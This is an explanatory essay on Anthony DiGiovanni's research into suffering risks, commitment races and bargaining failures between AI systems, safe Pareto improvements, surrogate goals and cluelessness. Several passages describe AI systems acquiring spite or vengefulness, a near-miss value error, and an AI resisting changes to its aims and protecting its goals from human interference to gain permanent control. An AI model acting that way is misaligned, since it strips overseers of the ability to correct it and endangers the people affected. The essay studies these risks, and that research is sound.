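# Anthony DiGiovanni on s-risks, commitment races, safe Pareto improvements and cluelessness

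## Who DiGiovanni is and his case for reducing s-risks

Anthony DiGiovanni is a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity that studies the worst outcomes advanced artificial intelligence might cause. He has a master's degree in statistics from the University of Michigan and was a research fellow at CLR in the summer of 2020. CLR's *Team* page now lists him as a Research Lead. CLR began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute and was renamed in March 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. Its main ethical concern, according to its *About us* page, is involuntary suffering, including that of animals and of artificial minds if they ever exist.

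DiGiovanni wants to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, which conflict between powerful AI systems, among other things, could cause. His 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* covers a proposed remedy for such conflict, changes to how these systems bargain that leave none of them worse off. In his work on cluelessness, he asks whether anyone can justifiably judge an effort like this to be good overall, given all its consequences.

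The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. An outcome is efficient if no such change is possible.

### What counts as an s-risk

CLR published DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* in September 2023. Following a 2016 article by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, he defines s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means significant relative to all the future suffering that intelligent life from Earth can be expected to have some control over, so a large absolute amount is not enough. The meat industry killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020, and DiGiovanni thinks the rise of factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in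 Earth's history. He still calls catastrophes on the scale of an s-risk unprecedented. Space settlement, together with astronomical numbers of digital minds, could make them possible, though philosophers disagree about whether such minds could suffer at all.

DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by how they arise, following a typology by the researcher Tobias Baumann. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. In slavery, the historical model, slaveholders mostly wanted labor and tolerated the suffering because they gave the victims little moral weight. A future civilization might likewise make vast numbers of digital minds do its computational work. The risk depends largely on how hard it is to build a capable mind that suffers little, which nobody yet knows. If it is easy, he thinks this s-risk is unlikely by default.

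Natural s-risks involve suffering that no agent causes. Animals on other planets may suffer from hunger, predation and disease, as wild animals do on Earth, and a civilization able to help them might not bother or might prefer to leave nature alone. Settling space would allow our descendants to relieve such suffering, but also to cause much more of it.

Agential s-risks are those in which an agent causes suffering deliberately. DiGiovanni first argues that, in people, Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together, so those who enjoy cruelty may also be unusually good at manipulation and unusually keen on power. A ruler like this, with a stable regime and advanced technology, could inflict suffering indefinitely. Retribution could do similar damage, since many people who would never want suffering for its own sake believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more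 than deterrence requires.

AI systems could acquire such motives in training. Evolution produced spite and vengefulness in humans, and DiGiovanni suspects that some training processes could select for them too. AI systems might also acquire them through imitation, and he cites the vengeful outputs of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. One chatbot's outputs are weak evidence of a lasting motive, but experiments can investigate the question, and the Center on Long-Term Risk now has a research agenda on how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in large language models.

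The "near miss" is a stranger mechanism, in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI humane values. An AI whose training went badly wrong would probably be indifferent to suffering, because most possible goals have nothing to do with it. But an AI with nearly humane values would already take suffering into account in its decisions, and a single error could make it increase suffering rather than reduce it. OpenAI had a low-stakes case of this kind of error in 2019, when researchers meant to train a language model to minimize text that people rated poorly and a bug made the model maximize it. That bug, in a small research model, is little evidence about whether such an error could get through testing and into a system with real power.

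Finally, AI systems with different goals might come into conflict. They might fail to reach a compromise and then inflict harm as a tactic, even though none of them values harm and all of them end up worse off. DiGiovanni argues that the known causes of war between rational human actors would also apply to rational machines.

### Three premises and their critics

DiGiovanni's case for working to reduce s-risks rests on three premises. The first is longtermism, the view that most of the beings we could affect will live in the long-term future and that we can predictably affect them for the better. His case depends on this premise. People who worry about human extinction can appeal to the interests of those alive today, but he noted in June 2022, in the thread *antimonyanthony's Quick takes*, that s-risks affecting beings in the near future "fortunately seem highly unlikely".

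The long-term effects of trying to reduce s-risks are hard to predict. Whether an s-risk occurs may depend on factors the present generation will never know about, and a small improvement meant to compound over centuries could fade or turn harmful. In 2023 DiGiovanni had two answers to this problem of cluelessness.

One was to look for persistent states, which the world does not leave for a very long time once it enters them. Suppose the world could soon settle into either of two such states, one much more prone to s-risks, and some intervention foreseeably makes the safer one more likely. Then we only have to forecast events up to the point where the world settles into one of them. AI is his main candidate for what would bring this about. A system with fixed aims judges any proposed change to those aims by the aims it already has, so it will generally resist the change. The first AI able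 both to outcompete its rivals and to protect its goals from human interference might therefore set the world's direction permanently. To show that this could be close, he cited a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers whose median date for machines outdoing human workers at every task was 2059. Expectations have since moved earlier with what DiGiovanni, in Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* in July 2026, called "really unprecedented AI progress".

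His other answer was to equip later generations, who will know more about the dangers they face. This still requires knowing what would help them reduce s-risks without accidentally increasing them. He thought norms against actions that risk immense suffering were a fairly safe choice.

Both answers shorten the forecast but still require one, because we can't prefer one persistent state to another without some idea of how their very long futures compare. DiGiovanni conceded in the guide that this might be "highly challenging".

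The second premise is that reducing intense suffering is among the top moral priorities. Several views support it. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give reducing suffering much more weight than other goals, and a view can be more or less suffering-focused. For example, if an act would cause one extra case of kidney stones and a thousand extra experiences of falling in love, someone who rejects it is more suffering-focused than someone who accepts it. Negative utilitarians go further and hold that, for at least some forms of suffering, no amount of good makes up for a net increase. A more moderate view, the Asymmetry, is that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral.

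DiGiovanni has described himself as a "suffering-focused AI safety researcher", and he gave some of his reasoning in a September 2020 note in his *Quick takes*. The note concerns the Repugnant Conclusion, the implication of total utilitarianism that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of wonderful ones. He points out that a life with a "welfare" of 1 might contain one unit of mild pleasure, or it might contain 1,000,001 units of happiness and 1,000,000 units of agony. The total utilitarian therefore has to say that enough lives of the second kind are better than a utopia whose inhabitants each have 1,000,000 units of happiness and never suffer. DiGiovanni finds this far worse than the usual version. The example is a good one, but its force depends on already doubting that happiness can cancel agony within a life, and classical utilitarians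 believe that it can.

That utilitarian is also the main opponent of the second premise, because if flourishing matters as much as suffering and s-risks are improbable, securing a good future may come first. DiGiovanni replies that people disagree about what is positively good, but nearly every view counts severe suffering as bad, so preventing it is a comparatively safe choice for someone unsure which view is right. The philosopher William MacAskill draws the opposite conclusion from moral uncertainty, arguing that we should prevent extinction first and let our descendants work out what matters. DiGiovanni answers that survival does not guarantee they will be able to do so. Civilizations that spread across space before reflecting on what matters might be too far apart to coordinate afterwards, and if AI systems had permanently disempowered humans, humans would have no say.

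He adds that few people work on s-risks, so the best opportunities may still be open. That may be less true now. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports a marked shift among longtermists towards risks from AI other than extinction, although that category is much wider than s-risks.

The third premise concerns where to focus efforts to reduce suffering. DiGiovanni holds that a small set of factors accounts for much of the suffering we should expect, and that making the worst futures more like the typical one would prevent many times more suffering than eliminating the suffering in the typical future. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a typical future contains 1 unit of suffering, but one future in a thousand contains a million. The terrible future then contributes 1,000 units to the expected total, and all the others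 together contribute about 1. Halving the chance of the terrible future would therefore reduce expected suffering by about 500 units, while eliminating suffering in all the others would reduce it by about 1.

Now make the terrible future one in a billion. It contributes a thousandth of a unit, and the priorities reverse.

This is why the improbability of s-risks is a serious objection. There is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future around something other than misery. DiGiovanni replies that technology could make expansion into space possible while also multiplying the harm that powerful agents do in pursuit of other goals. He gives no probability and acknowledges that he has not shown s-risks to be highly probable. He claims only that they are probably not so unlikely that we may ignore them, as some decision theorists would have us ignore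 extremely small chances of enormous harm. Slavery, war and factory farming make the mechanisms credible, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely those mechanisms are to operate on a cosmic scale, and the calculation depends on that likelihood.

### Why aligned AI would not settle the matter

DiGiovanni thinks alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their human designers or users intend, is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI.

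Aligning AI with human intentions isn't sufficient to avoid the worst outcomes, because those intentions may be part of the problem. Most people have given little thought to digital minds, and an AI that faithfully served human values might spread sentient life widely while doing little about the suffering in it. An AI that reliably obeys its owner will also obey a sadistic owner. Alignment isn't necessary either, because avoiding the worst outcomes may take less than full control. Developers might manage to steer an AI away from spite or disastrous bargaining strategies even if they fail to give it the goals they wanted. Keeping malevolent people out of power could also be easier than predicting how an AI will behave.

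Alignment work could still help reduce s-risks. An uncontrolled AI might run great numbers of suffering computations to carry out its plans, or start conflicts, and success at alignment would give people time to think before they settle space. But partial progress could turn a harmlessly indifferent system into a near miss, and any progress at all could strengthen a tyrant. Weighing these possibilities, DiGiovanni concluded that alignment work is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks. His conclusion leaves open that alignment is well worth pursuing for other reasons, such as preventing extinction.

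### Targeted and broad interventions

Within technical AI work, he instead preferred research on cooperation between AI systems, which includes safe Pareto improvements. He counts this as a targeted intervention, meaning one that blocks a specific path to an s-risk. He also lists coordination between AI companies, so that a race does not push them to skimp on safety, and tighter security and internal checks, so that no malevolent person can take over a powerful system.

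Broad interventions target conditions common to many paths to s-risks. Examples include arguing publicly for giving severe suffering more weight, widening the range of beings that people care about, making political institutions more conducive to compromise, and building knowledge for later use.

A targeted plan changes few variables, so it has fewer chances to do unintended harm, but it depends on a particular prediction about the future, which may be false. A broad plan can still work if its prediction is wrong, but it changes far more of the world. For example, if more people come to value other species and digital minds, they may create more of them, some with miserable lives, and a near miss in an AI trained to care about these beings would do more harm. Advocacy can also cancel out, as when one group lobbies against space exploration and another lobbies for it. In 2023, DiGiovanni did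 not conclude that either kind of plan was better.

### Later doubts

He has since become much more pessimistic about telling good interventions from bad ones. In June 2025, in his *Quick takes*, he considered whether one might do good within a limited domain while ignoring effects elsewhere. He thought research on humane slaughter of invertebrates met this standard, but he knew of no effort to prevent digital suffering that he could expect to do good overall even within that domain. By 2026 he had turned against both of his earlier answers to cluelessness. DiGiovanni now argues that any concrete attempt to equip future people probably has large side effects on which persistent state the world ends up in, and so is subject to all the uncertainty of trying to choose that state directly.

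Magnus Vinding, a writer on suffering-focused ethics whose books DiGiovanni cites throughout the guide, disputes the practical conclusion. He argues in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* that virtues can still direct us towards reducing suffering even if no theory about consequences can.

DiGiovanni still works on conflict between AI systems, one of the mechanisms he described in 2023, but he has doubts. In his 2026 agenda, he warns that even interventions meant only to keep safe Pareto improvements available could have "large and negative off-target effects".

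## Why capable AI systems may fail to reach a bargain

War destroys things that both sides could have shared. Suppose two countries claim a territory worth 100 to each, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Each can expect 30 from war (half of 100, minus 20). An even split would give each 50, and any split that leaves both with more than 30 is better for both than fighting. Two countries that understood this would seem to have no reason to fight, and very intelligent AI systems should understand it at least as well.

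In the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examined this puzzle for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. In one post, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, they call a conflict costly if everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome. They ask how such a conflict could arise between agents that always choose whatever has the highest expected value given their own beliefs and preferences. Their answer builds on a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon about why rational states go to war.

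One cause is private information. The two countries could divide the territory according to each side's chance of winning, but a country that claims to be strong may be bluffing. If its rival thinks so, attacking can seem worthwhile. Another cause is the inability to make binding promises. A country whose rival is growing stronger may attack now, because the rival can't commit to leaving it alone later. The last main cause is miscoordination, in which both sides want a deal and could keep to one, but each insists on terms that the other has already ruled out.

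AGIs might be much better than countries at proving their strength and keeping their word. An AGI could let a rival inspect a copy of it, or two AGIs could build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. An AGI with a weakness to hide could offer to reveal its secrets if the other side first binds itself not to exploit them.

Clifton and colleagues see several ways capable AI systems might still fail to reach a bargain. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves. A system that could build a more transparent successor might fall behind its rivals while doing so. Very complex civilizations might have to run resource-intensive simulations of each other to find out how willing the other side is to fight. DiGiovanni adds in his own comment that reading a rival's source code builds trust only if you can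 verify that the code governs what the rival does. Partial progress could even make things worse, since an agent whose threats are more credible has more reason to make them.

Conflict could happen under these conditions, but the 2022 post gives no probabilities for them. Most of them would also become less of a problem as the systems improved. Miscoordination might persist, because even an agent that can commit and disclose perfectly may have to commit before it knows what others have committed to.

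### Commitment races

In a commitment race, agents hurry to bind themselves to demands before learning what others have bound themselves to. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, named the problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), though he notes that people had been thinking about it since 2009. He models it on the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver can now only swerve or crash, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

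Kokotajlo has in mind agents that care only about the consequences of their choices, not about whether a rival is getting its way by bullying. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will itself give in to any threat it believes. It therefore gains by committing early, before it learns about its rivals and before it has thought carefully about what to commit to. "Early" here means before the agent learns of the other's choice, even if the other chose first.

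He imagines two AGIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard mathematical definitions of a fair split, but they sometimes give different results. When the two AGIs meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war, although each had only meant to protect itself.

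Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argued that they might be more common among AIs, because an AI could make a devastating commitment simply by altering its code and might have less reason to worry about its reputation. He did not think disaster was the default outcome, and he wasn't certain the problem was a big one.

DiGiovanni gives a simpler example in his 2026 agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. During that delay, both lock in the demand. Their demands add up to 120% of the resource, and neither successor can back down.

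DiGiovanni claims that AIs won't necessarily avoid conflict by making conditional commitments, which are binding policies whose actions depend on what the other party has committed to. For example, each AI could demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible demand, in which case it takes whatever is left. But if one AI expects its rival to back down, it can commit to demanding 90% and leave the rival with 10%. An AI that foresees this may keep its own demand unconditional. The other AI can reason in the same way, so their demands may still be incompatible. An AI that feared conflict enough might promise to back down anyway and accept the risk of exploitation.

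Conditional commitments work well in some other games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If each commits to cooperate only with a player who has made the same commitment, neither can gain by exploiting the other. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni calls the Prisoner's Dilemma a collective action problem, because the players agree on the outcome they want and only need a way to reach it. In a bargaining problem, they want different efficient outcomes. He sees no obvious guarantee that greater capability solves bargaining problems, since the obstacle is another agent that may be growing more capable too.

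### The Scheduling Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows how bargaining can fail even between agents that are very good at making commitments. In a program game, the players simultaneously submit computer programs that can read each other before choosing an action. Each program works as a conditional commitment.

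In the paper's Scheduling Game, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting between them. There are three possible time slots, and the meeting happens only if both assistants choose the same one. Player 1's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Player 2: slot 1 | Player 2: slot 2 | Player 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
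| **Player 1: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 could submit a stubborn program, "always slot 1". Whether this is wise depends on what player 1 expects from player 2. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will probably submit a flexible program, which chooses slot 1 if it reads "always slot 1" in the other player's code and slot 2 otherwise. This expectation is reasonable, because the flexible program gets player 2's favorite slot from anyone willing to yield and avoids a clash with anyone who always insists on slot 1.

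Player 1 earns 3 by submitting "always slot 1" against the flexible program. Any other program earns at most 1, because the flexible program responds to it by choosing slot 2. But "always slot 1" is risky, since player 2 may also be stubborn and submit "always slot 2". Player 1 would then earn nothing, whereas yielding would have earned 1.

Suppose player 1 assigns probability *p* to the flexible program and 1 − *p* to the stubborn one. Submitting "always slot 1" has an expected value of 3*p*. Yielding with "always slot 2" earns 1 either way, and no other program does better than that. Stubbornness is therefore best whenever *p* is more than one third. At *p* = 60%, it has an expected value of 1.8.

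Player 2 faces the mirror image of this choice. If player 2 also thinks the other is more than one-third likely to be flexible, the best program to submit is "always slot 2". The two stubborn programs then choose slots 1 and 2, and both players get 0. Both would have done better by agreeing on any of the three slots. Two flexible programs would also have failed, since each would detect no stubborn opponent and choose its own player's favorite slot.

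Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best response to the other's actual strategy. The two stubborn programs are not a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 would have yielded and earned 1 if it had known that player 2 would submit "always slot 2". Assuming a Nash equilibrium would therefore rule out the failure that DiGiovanni and colleagues want to study. They instead assume a subjective equilibrium, in which each player maximizes expected value given its own, possibly wrong, beliefs about the other's program. This assumption also strengthens their case for renegotiation, the remedy they propose, because their results don't depend on the players predicting each other correctly.

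Because of this assumption, the model can't be used to estimate how often bargaining would fail. Players can hold almost any beliefs in a subjective equilibrium, so the Scheduling Game shows only that rational players could end up with nothing, not that they probably would. Players who had met many similar opponents might have learned not to count on their opponents' flexibility. But the example does isolate miscoordination well, because the players fail even though they know all the payoffs, can read each other's code exactly and can bind themselves to almost any policy.

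### Would fairness or a better decision theory help?

A common response is that an AI should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy. For example, if an even split is fair and a rival demands 80%, the AI could accept with a probability slightly below 62.5%. The rival would then get slightly less than 50% on average, and would have been better off asking for half.

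An AI may choose its bargaining policy without adjusting to its rival, so as not to be exploited. This works well if the rival adjusts its demand to the AI's policy, but the rival may have chosen its own policy the same way. DiGiovanni argues that the Fair Policy fully solves the problem only if virtually all powerful agents adopt it, and he sees no strong reason to expect that. AIs that have dealt with different opponents might learn different ways of bargaining, each effective against the opponents that AI expects to face.

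Others appeal to updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have wanted to adopt before it learned what it now knows. In theory, it doesn't need to race to commit, because if it learns that a rival has made a huge demand, it can respond as though it had committed in advance.

DiGiovanni accepts that an agent that can really reason this way, and can convince others that it does, may avoid commitments that are foolish simply because it failed to consider a better option. But he thinks both conditions are big assumptions. Even if they hold, two updateless agents that each refuse to let the other's demand influence them are still playing Chicken. Each will hold firm if its original beliefs make the other seem likely enough to give in, and those beliefs need not match, so both may hold firm. Kokotajlo had already treated updatelessness as a source of commitment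 races, arguing that adopting it is like making many commitments at once. In his 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni sets aside whether updateless agents need commitments in the usual sense, and counts a resolution to decide updatelessly as itself a commitment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented timeless decision theory, suspected that two perfectly rational superintelligences with common knowledge about each other could avoid mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. DiGiovanni replied that in a commitment race the agents don't have common knowledge before they choose their programs. In asymmetric games, several outcomes may also look fair. He also doubts that all superintelligences would converge on one way of making decisions, because well-informed people still disagree about the fundamentals of decision theory. That disagreement is fairly weak evidence about what superintelligences would conclude.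 His point that a shared theory isn't enough is more persuasive, because two agents could accept the same theory and still model the situation differently or rely on different evidence about each other.

### Could a superintelligence easily solve it?

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is the most direct challenge. It argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) faces little time pressure, because it can refuse to simulate its rival until it has thought through its own commitment. Its rival can do the same, so both have reason to choose demands that are likely to be compatible. If they guessed slightly wrong, graduated punishment would limit the damage.

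Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, then destroys another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both sides end up with 47%, a small loss. But in DiGiovanni's example, where both sides demand 60%, the same rule would leave each with 20% and destroy the other 60%. The scheme depends on the demands overlapping very little, and the author expected superintelligences to guess well enough for that.

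The author soon became less confident, first giving the solution a 75% chance of working and then, on April 16, reporting a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent that punishes excessive demands could add an exception for any rival that made an irrevocable commitment before it could have known about the exception. Giving in to such a rival avoids a fight and doesn't seem to encourage more of them, because they commit without knowing about the exception. But if agents add this exception, committing early and blindly becomes advantageous after all, and the race may start again. The author still thinks graduated punishment might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

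DiGiovanni expects that smart agents "will likely avoid catastrophic conflict overall". Fair demands are generally safer than aggressive ones, since more agents will accept them. But he thinks some people are too confident that the problem will solve itself. He thinks an AI would need rather extreme preferences or beliefs to find the risk of conflict worthwhile, but he doesn't think we can rule this out for AIs whose values differ from ours.

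When a commenter on his 2023 post asked why humans shouldn't leave these problems to the AIs, DiGiovanni agreed that some of the work can wait. But he worries that early systems might have to make commitments before they can reason well about them, and that developers might build bad commitments into those systems. He wants to identify commitments that are probably bad so that he can advise against them. One of his examples is training an AI to follow the Fair Policy "with no other robustness measures".

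## Safe Pareto improvements: how they work and when agents would accept them

Two sides that can't agree on a division might still agree to fight less destructively. Take the two countries that can each expect 30 from a war over a territory worth 100. Suppose they agree that a coin toss will decide who gets it if their talks fail. Each then keeps its even chance of winning and avoids 20 in damage, so each can expect 50. Neither has to lower its demands or accept the other's idea of a fair division. If the talks would have succeeded anyway, nothing changes.

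This is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to the parties' bargaining strategies that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). It grew out of a narrower idea, the surrogate goal, which Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2016, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

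Let *p* be the list of strategies that the parties would otherwise use. An SPI is a transformation *f* that turns *p* into new strategies *f*(*p*) and, for every *p* in a given space, gives each party at least as high a payoff as under *p*. DiGiovanni and colleagues also require at least one party to do strictly better for at least one *p*.

An agreement on a fair split doesn't meet this definition, because an even split of the territory is worse for a country whose original strategy would have won it 70. To know whether the split benefits them both, the countries would have to agree on what would have happened without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that the countries may honestly disagree about this, and that each has a reason to claim it would have done well. An SPI avoids the question because it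 works for every original strategy in the space.

### Surrogate goals

Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative ads about Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and she follows through, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers. But Bob could have given the agent a surrogate goal by making it mind Alice burning $100 as much as it minds her spending it on ads. Alice can then threaten to burn the money and is just as likely to get her way. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing. Baumann (2017) called such a goal a "honeypot" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

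But if the agent cares about both threats equally, Alice has no reason to switch to the harmless one. DiGiovanni would therefore make the harmless threat slightly more effective for its cost. For example, the agent could be as likely to give in to a threat to burn $100 as to a threat to spend $101 on ads. Alice would then prefer to threaten to burn money, and she would have almost no reason to change her demands.

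Alice also has to believe that the agent will respond this way. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to the other, which makes the surrogate goal hard to calibrate.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and compared several ways of giving a model the surrogate goal. Only explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning the model on its own responses to ordinary threats worked best, closely followed by a three-step method in which the model checks for a threat against the surrogate goal, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten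 version in a fresh context. The fresh context matters because a model may be less likely to give in if its context reveals that the threat is harmless.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, the method changed the models' behavior by at most about 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that fairly simple methods worked. No scenario included a live threatener, so the experiments don't show whether a real Alice would believe the agent and switch threats.

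### Renegotiation

Another kind of SPI leaves the threats alone and changes what happens when bargaining fails. In an example from DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda, agents A and B negotiate over the values of a successor AI. A demands 50% of the say over those values, whatever B does. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total 130%, so B triggers the device.

Now suppose both agents use renegotiation programs. These programs keep the original demands. If bargaining fails against another such program, they accept an agreed outcome that is better for both agents. A still demands 50% and B 80%, so they still fail to agree. But both programs then propose that each agent try to take over without using a doomsday device. One side may still lose everything in the conflict, but the conflict does less damage.

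In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, a renegotiation program first reads the other player's program. It runs its own original program, called its default, if the other isn't a renegotiation program. If both are renegotiation programs, each works out what the two defaults would do against each other. When that result is inefficient, each program looks up its preferred replacement, which must be at least as good for both players. If both programs prefer the same replacement, they carry it out. Otherwise the default result stands.

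In the Scheduling Game, the defaults "always slot 1" and "always slot 2" leave both players with 0. If both programs replace any failed meeting with slot 3, each player gets 1.

A player who is certain of not being punished for being willing to renegotiate never expects to lose by it. Without such punishment, player 1 gets the same payoff as before if player 2's program doesn't renegotiate or proposes a different replacement, and does at least as well as before if the replacements match. Because this shows only that renegotiating is at least as good as not renegotiating, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that players renegotiate when the two options are tied.

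### What the players can secure

Renegotiation can reproduce the original problem. Player 1 might propose slot 1 as the replacement while player 2 proposes slot 2, and both would again get 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each program name a set of acceptable replacements. If the sets overlap, a rule known in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. They argue that choosing this rule doesn't create another bargaining problem, because a player who dislikes the rule can get the same results by changing its set.

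If the players can use a shared lottery, player 1 can safely add every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 between 1 and 3 to those it accepts. These run from slot 3, worth (1, 1), to slot 1, worth (3, 1). Player 2 gets 1 from all of them, so it has no reason to reject slot 1 in the hope of getting another. Player 2 can likewise accept everything from (1, 1) to (1, 3), and the only outcome in both ranges is (1, 1).

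This point is the Pareto meet minimum (PMM), where each player gets their payoff from their least-preferred efficient outcome. The efficient payoffs in the game's table are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Each player's lower payoff is 1, so the PMM is (1, 1). Lotteries between slots 1 and 2 are also efficient, but they never give either player less than 1.

The sets must also depend on the opponent's program. Suppose that, against one opponent, player 1 would otherwise have got 1.5 and player 2 would have got 0.5. If player 1 always accepted (1, 1), the rule might pick that outcome, leaving player 1 half a unit worse off. A conditional set avoids this because, against that opponent, player 1 adds only outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and itself at least 1.5.

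DiGiovanni and colleagues' main theorem is that if players expect no punishment for extending their sets in this way, doing so never lowers their expected value. If all players do it, each gets at least their PMM payoff.

The players may still fall well short of efficiency. In the Scheduling Game, tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give each player an average payoff of 2, twice the PMM payoff. But suppose player 1 thinks player 2 would probably accept slot 1. If player 1 also accepts the coin toss, player 2 has a reason to reject slot 1 and hold out for the toss, which would lower player 1's payoff by one unit. Player 1 may therefore reject the toss, and player 2 may reject it for the same reason. Further rounds of renegotiation don't guarantee a better result. DiGiovanni and colleagues construct a case in which each player expects the other to concede almost everything by the last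 round, so both make only tiny concessions and end up barely above the PMM.

The guarantee can be weak even when a conflict is quite costly. In the territory example, giving up everything is an efficient outcome, since the other country then gets the full 100. The PMM is therefore (0, 0). A war that leaves each country with 30 is better for both than the PMM, so the theorem does not rule it out. The theorem matters when conflict is worse for someone than total surrender. Macé and colleagues conclude in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that players facing mutually assured destruction would avoid annihilation if both would rather yield to any demand. This guarantee is valuable to someone whose main concern is the worst outcomes.

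### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem assumes that the players commit simultaneously, or at least independently. In a commitment race, an AI might instead announce its commitment early to influence its rival. DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the core argument didn't seem to depend on simultaneity, but he wants to check this more carefully because moving first changes the incentives.

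The assumption about punishment is harder to defend. DiGiovanni argues that A can offer B a fallback outcome on the condition that B doesn't bargain harder against agents that use SPIs. If B did bargain harder, it would lose the fallback that made doing so worth the risk. But this supposes that B responds to the details of A's program. B might avoid looking at those details for fear of being exploited, and check only whether A uses SPIs. If B refuses to use SPIs itself, it has no fallback to lose, and it might bargain harder against everyone who uses them. This objection is serious because the same fear of exploitation helps drive commitment races.

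DiGiovanni also credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with finding a flaw in Algorithm 2, the program that uses conditional sets. Although its sets vary with the opponent, the extended version offers the PMM as a fallback to anyone who uses a program of the same general type. A rival therefore has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The theorem still holds, but its assumption that players expect no such response becomes less plausible. The proposed repair is to make the fallback conditional on the rival not becoming more aggressive. DiGiovanni thinks this is probably straightforward, but he hasn't yet formally confirmed that it works.

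Such conditions are useful only if agents can verify each other's counterfactual behavior. A has to know both what B demands and what B would have demanded if A had refused the SPI. In a program game, A can find out by reading B's code, but real AI systems may be less transparent. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might make verification easier. If an AI has a surrogate goal and full control of the bargaining, its rivals might only need to verify that its goals have changed. He lists this as a question for research.

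### Token games

Sauerberg and Oesterheld have developed another approach, in which players jointly make commitments that others can check by observing their actions. The players first commit to act in the original game according to the moves they announce in a token game. The token game has the same strategic structure as the original but better payoffs, so the players should approach it in the same way.

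In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Every outcome except a crash is worth 6 in total. In the token game, each driver writes down "dare" or "swerve". Whatever they write, they actually play a safe outcome and make payments that give each driver the payoff the written moves would have produced.

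If both drivers write "dare", each must end up with −9, although the safe outcome was worth 6 to them in total. That leaves a surplus of 24. The drivers can't keep it without changing the game, but they can sell an outsider the right to it beforehand and split the price. If the outsider thinks each driver will write "dare" one time in six, the chance that both do is 1 in 36, so the right is worth two thirds of a unit. The drivers keep their share of the price whatever they write, so their incentives don't change.

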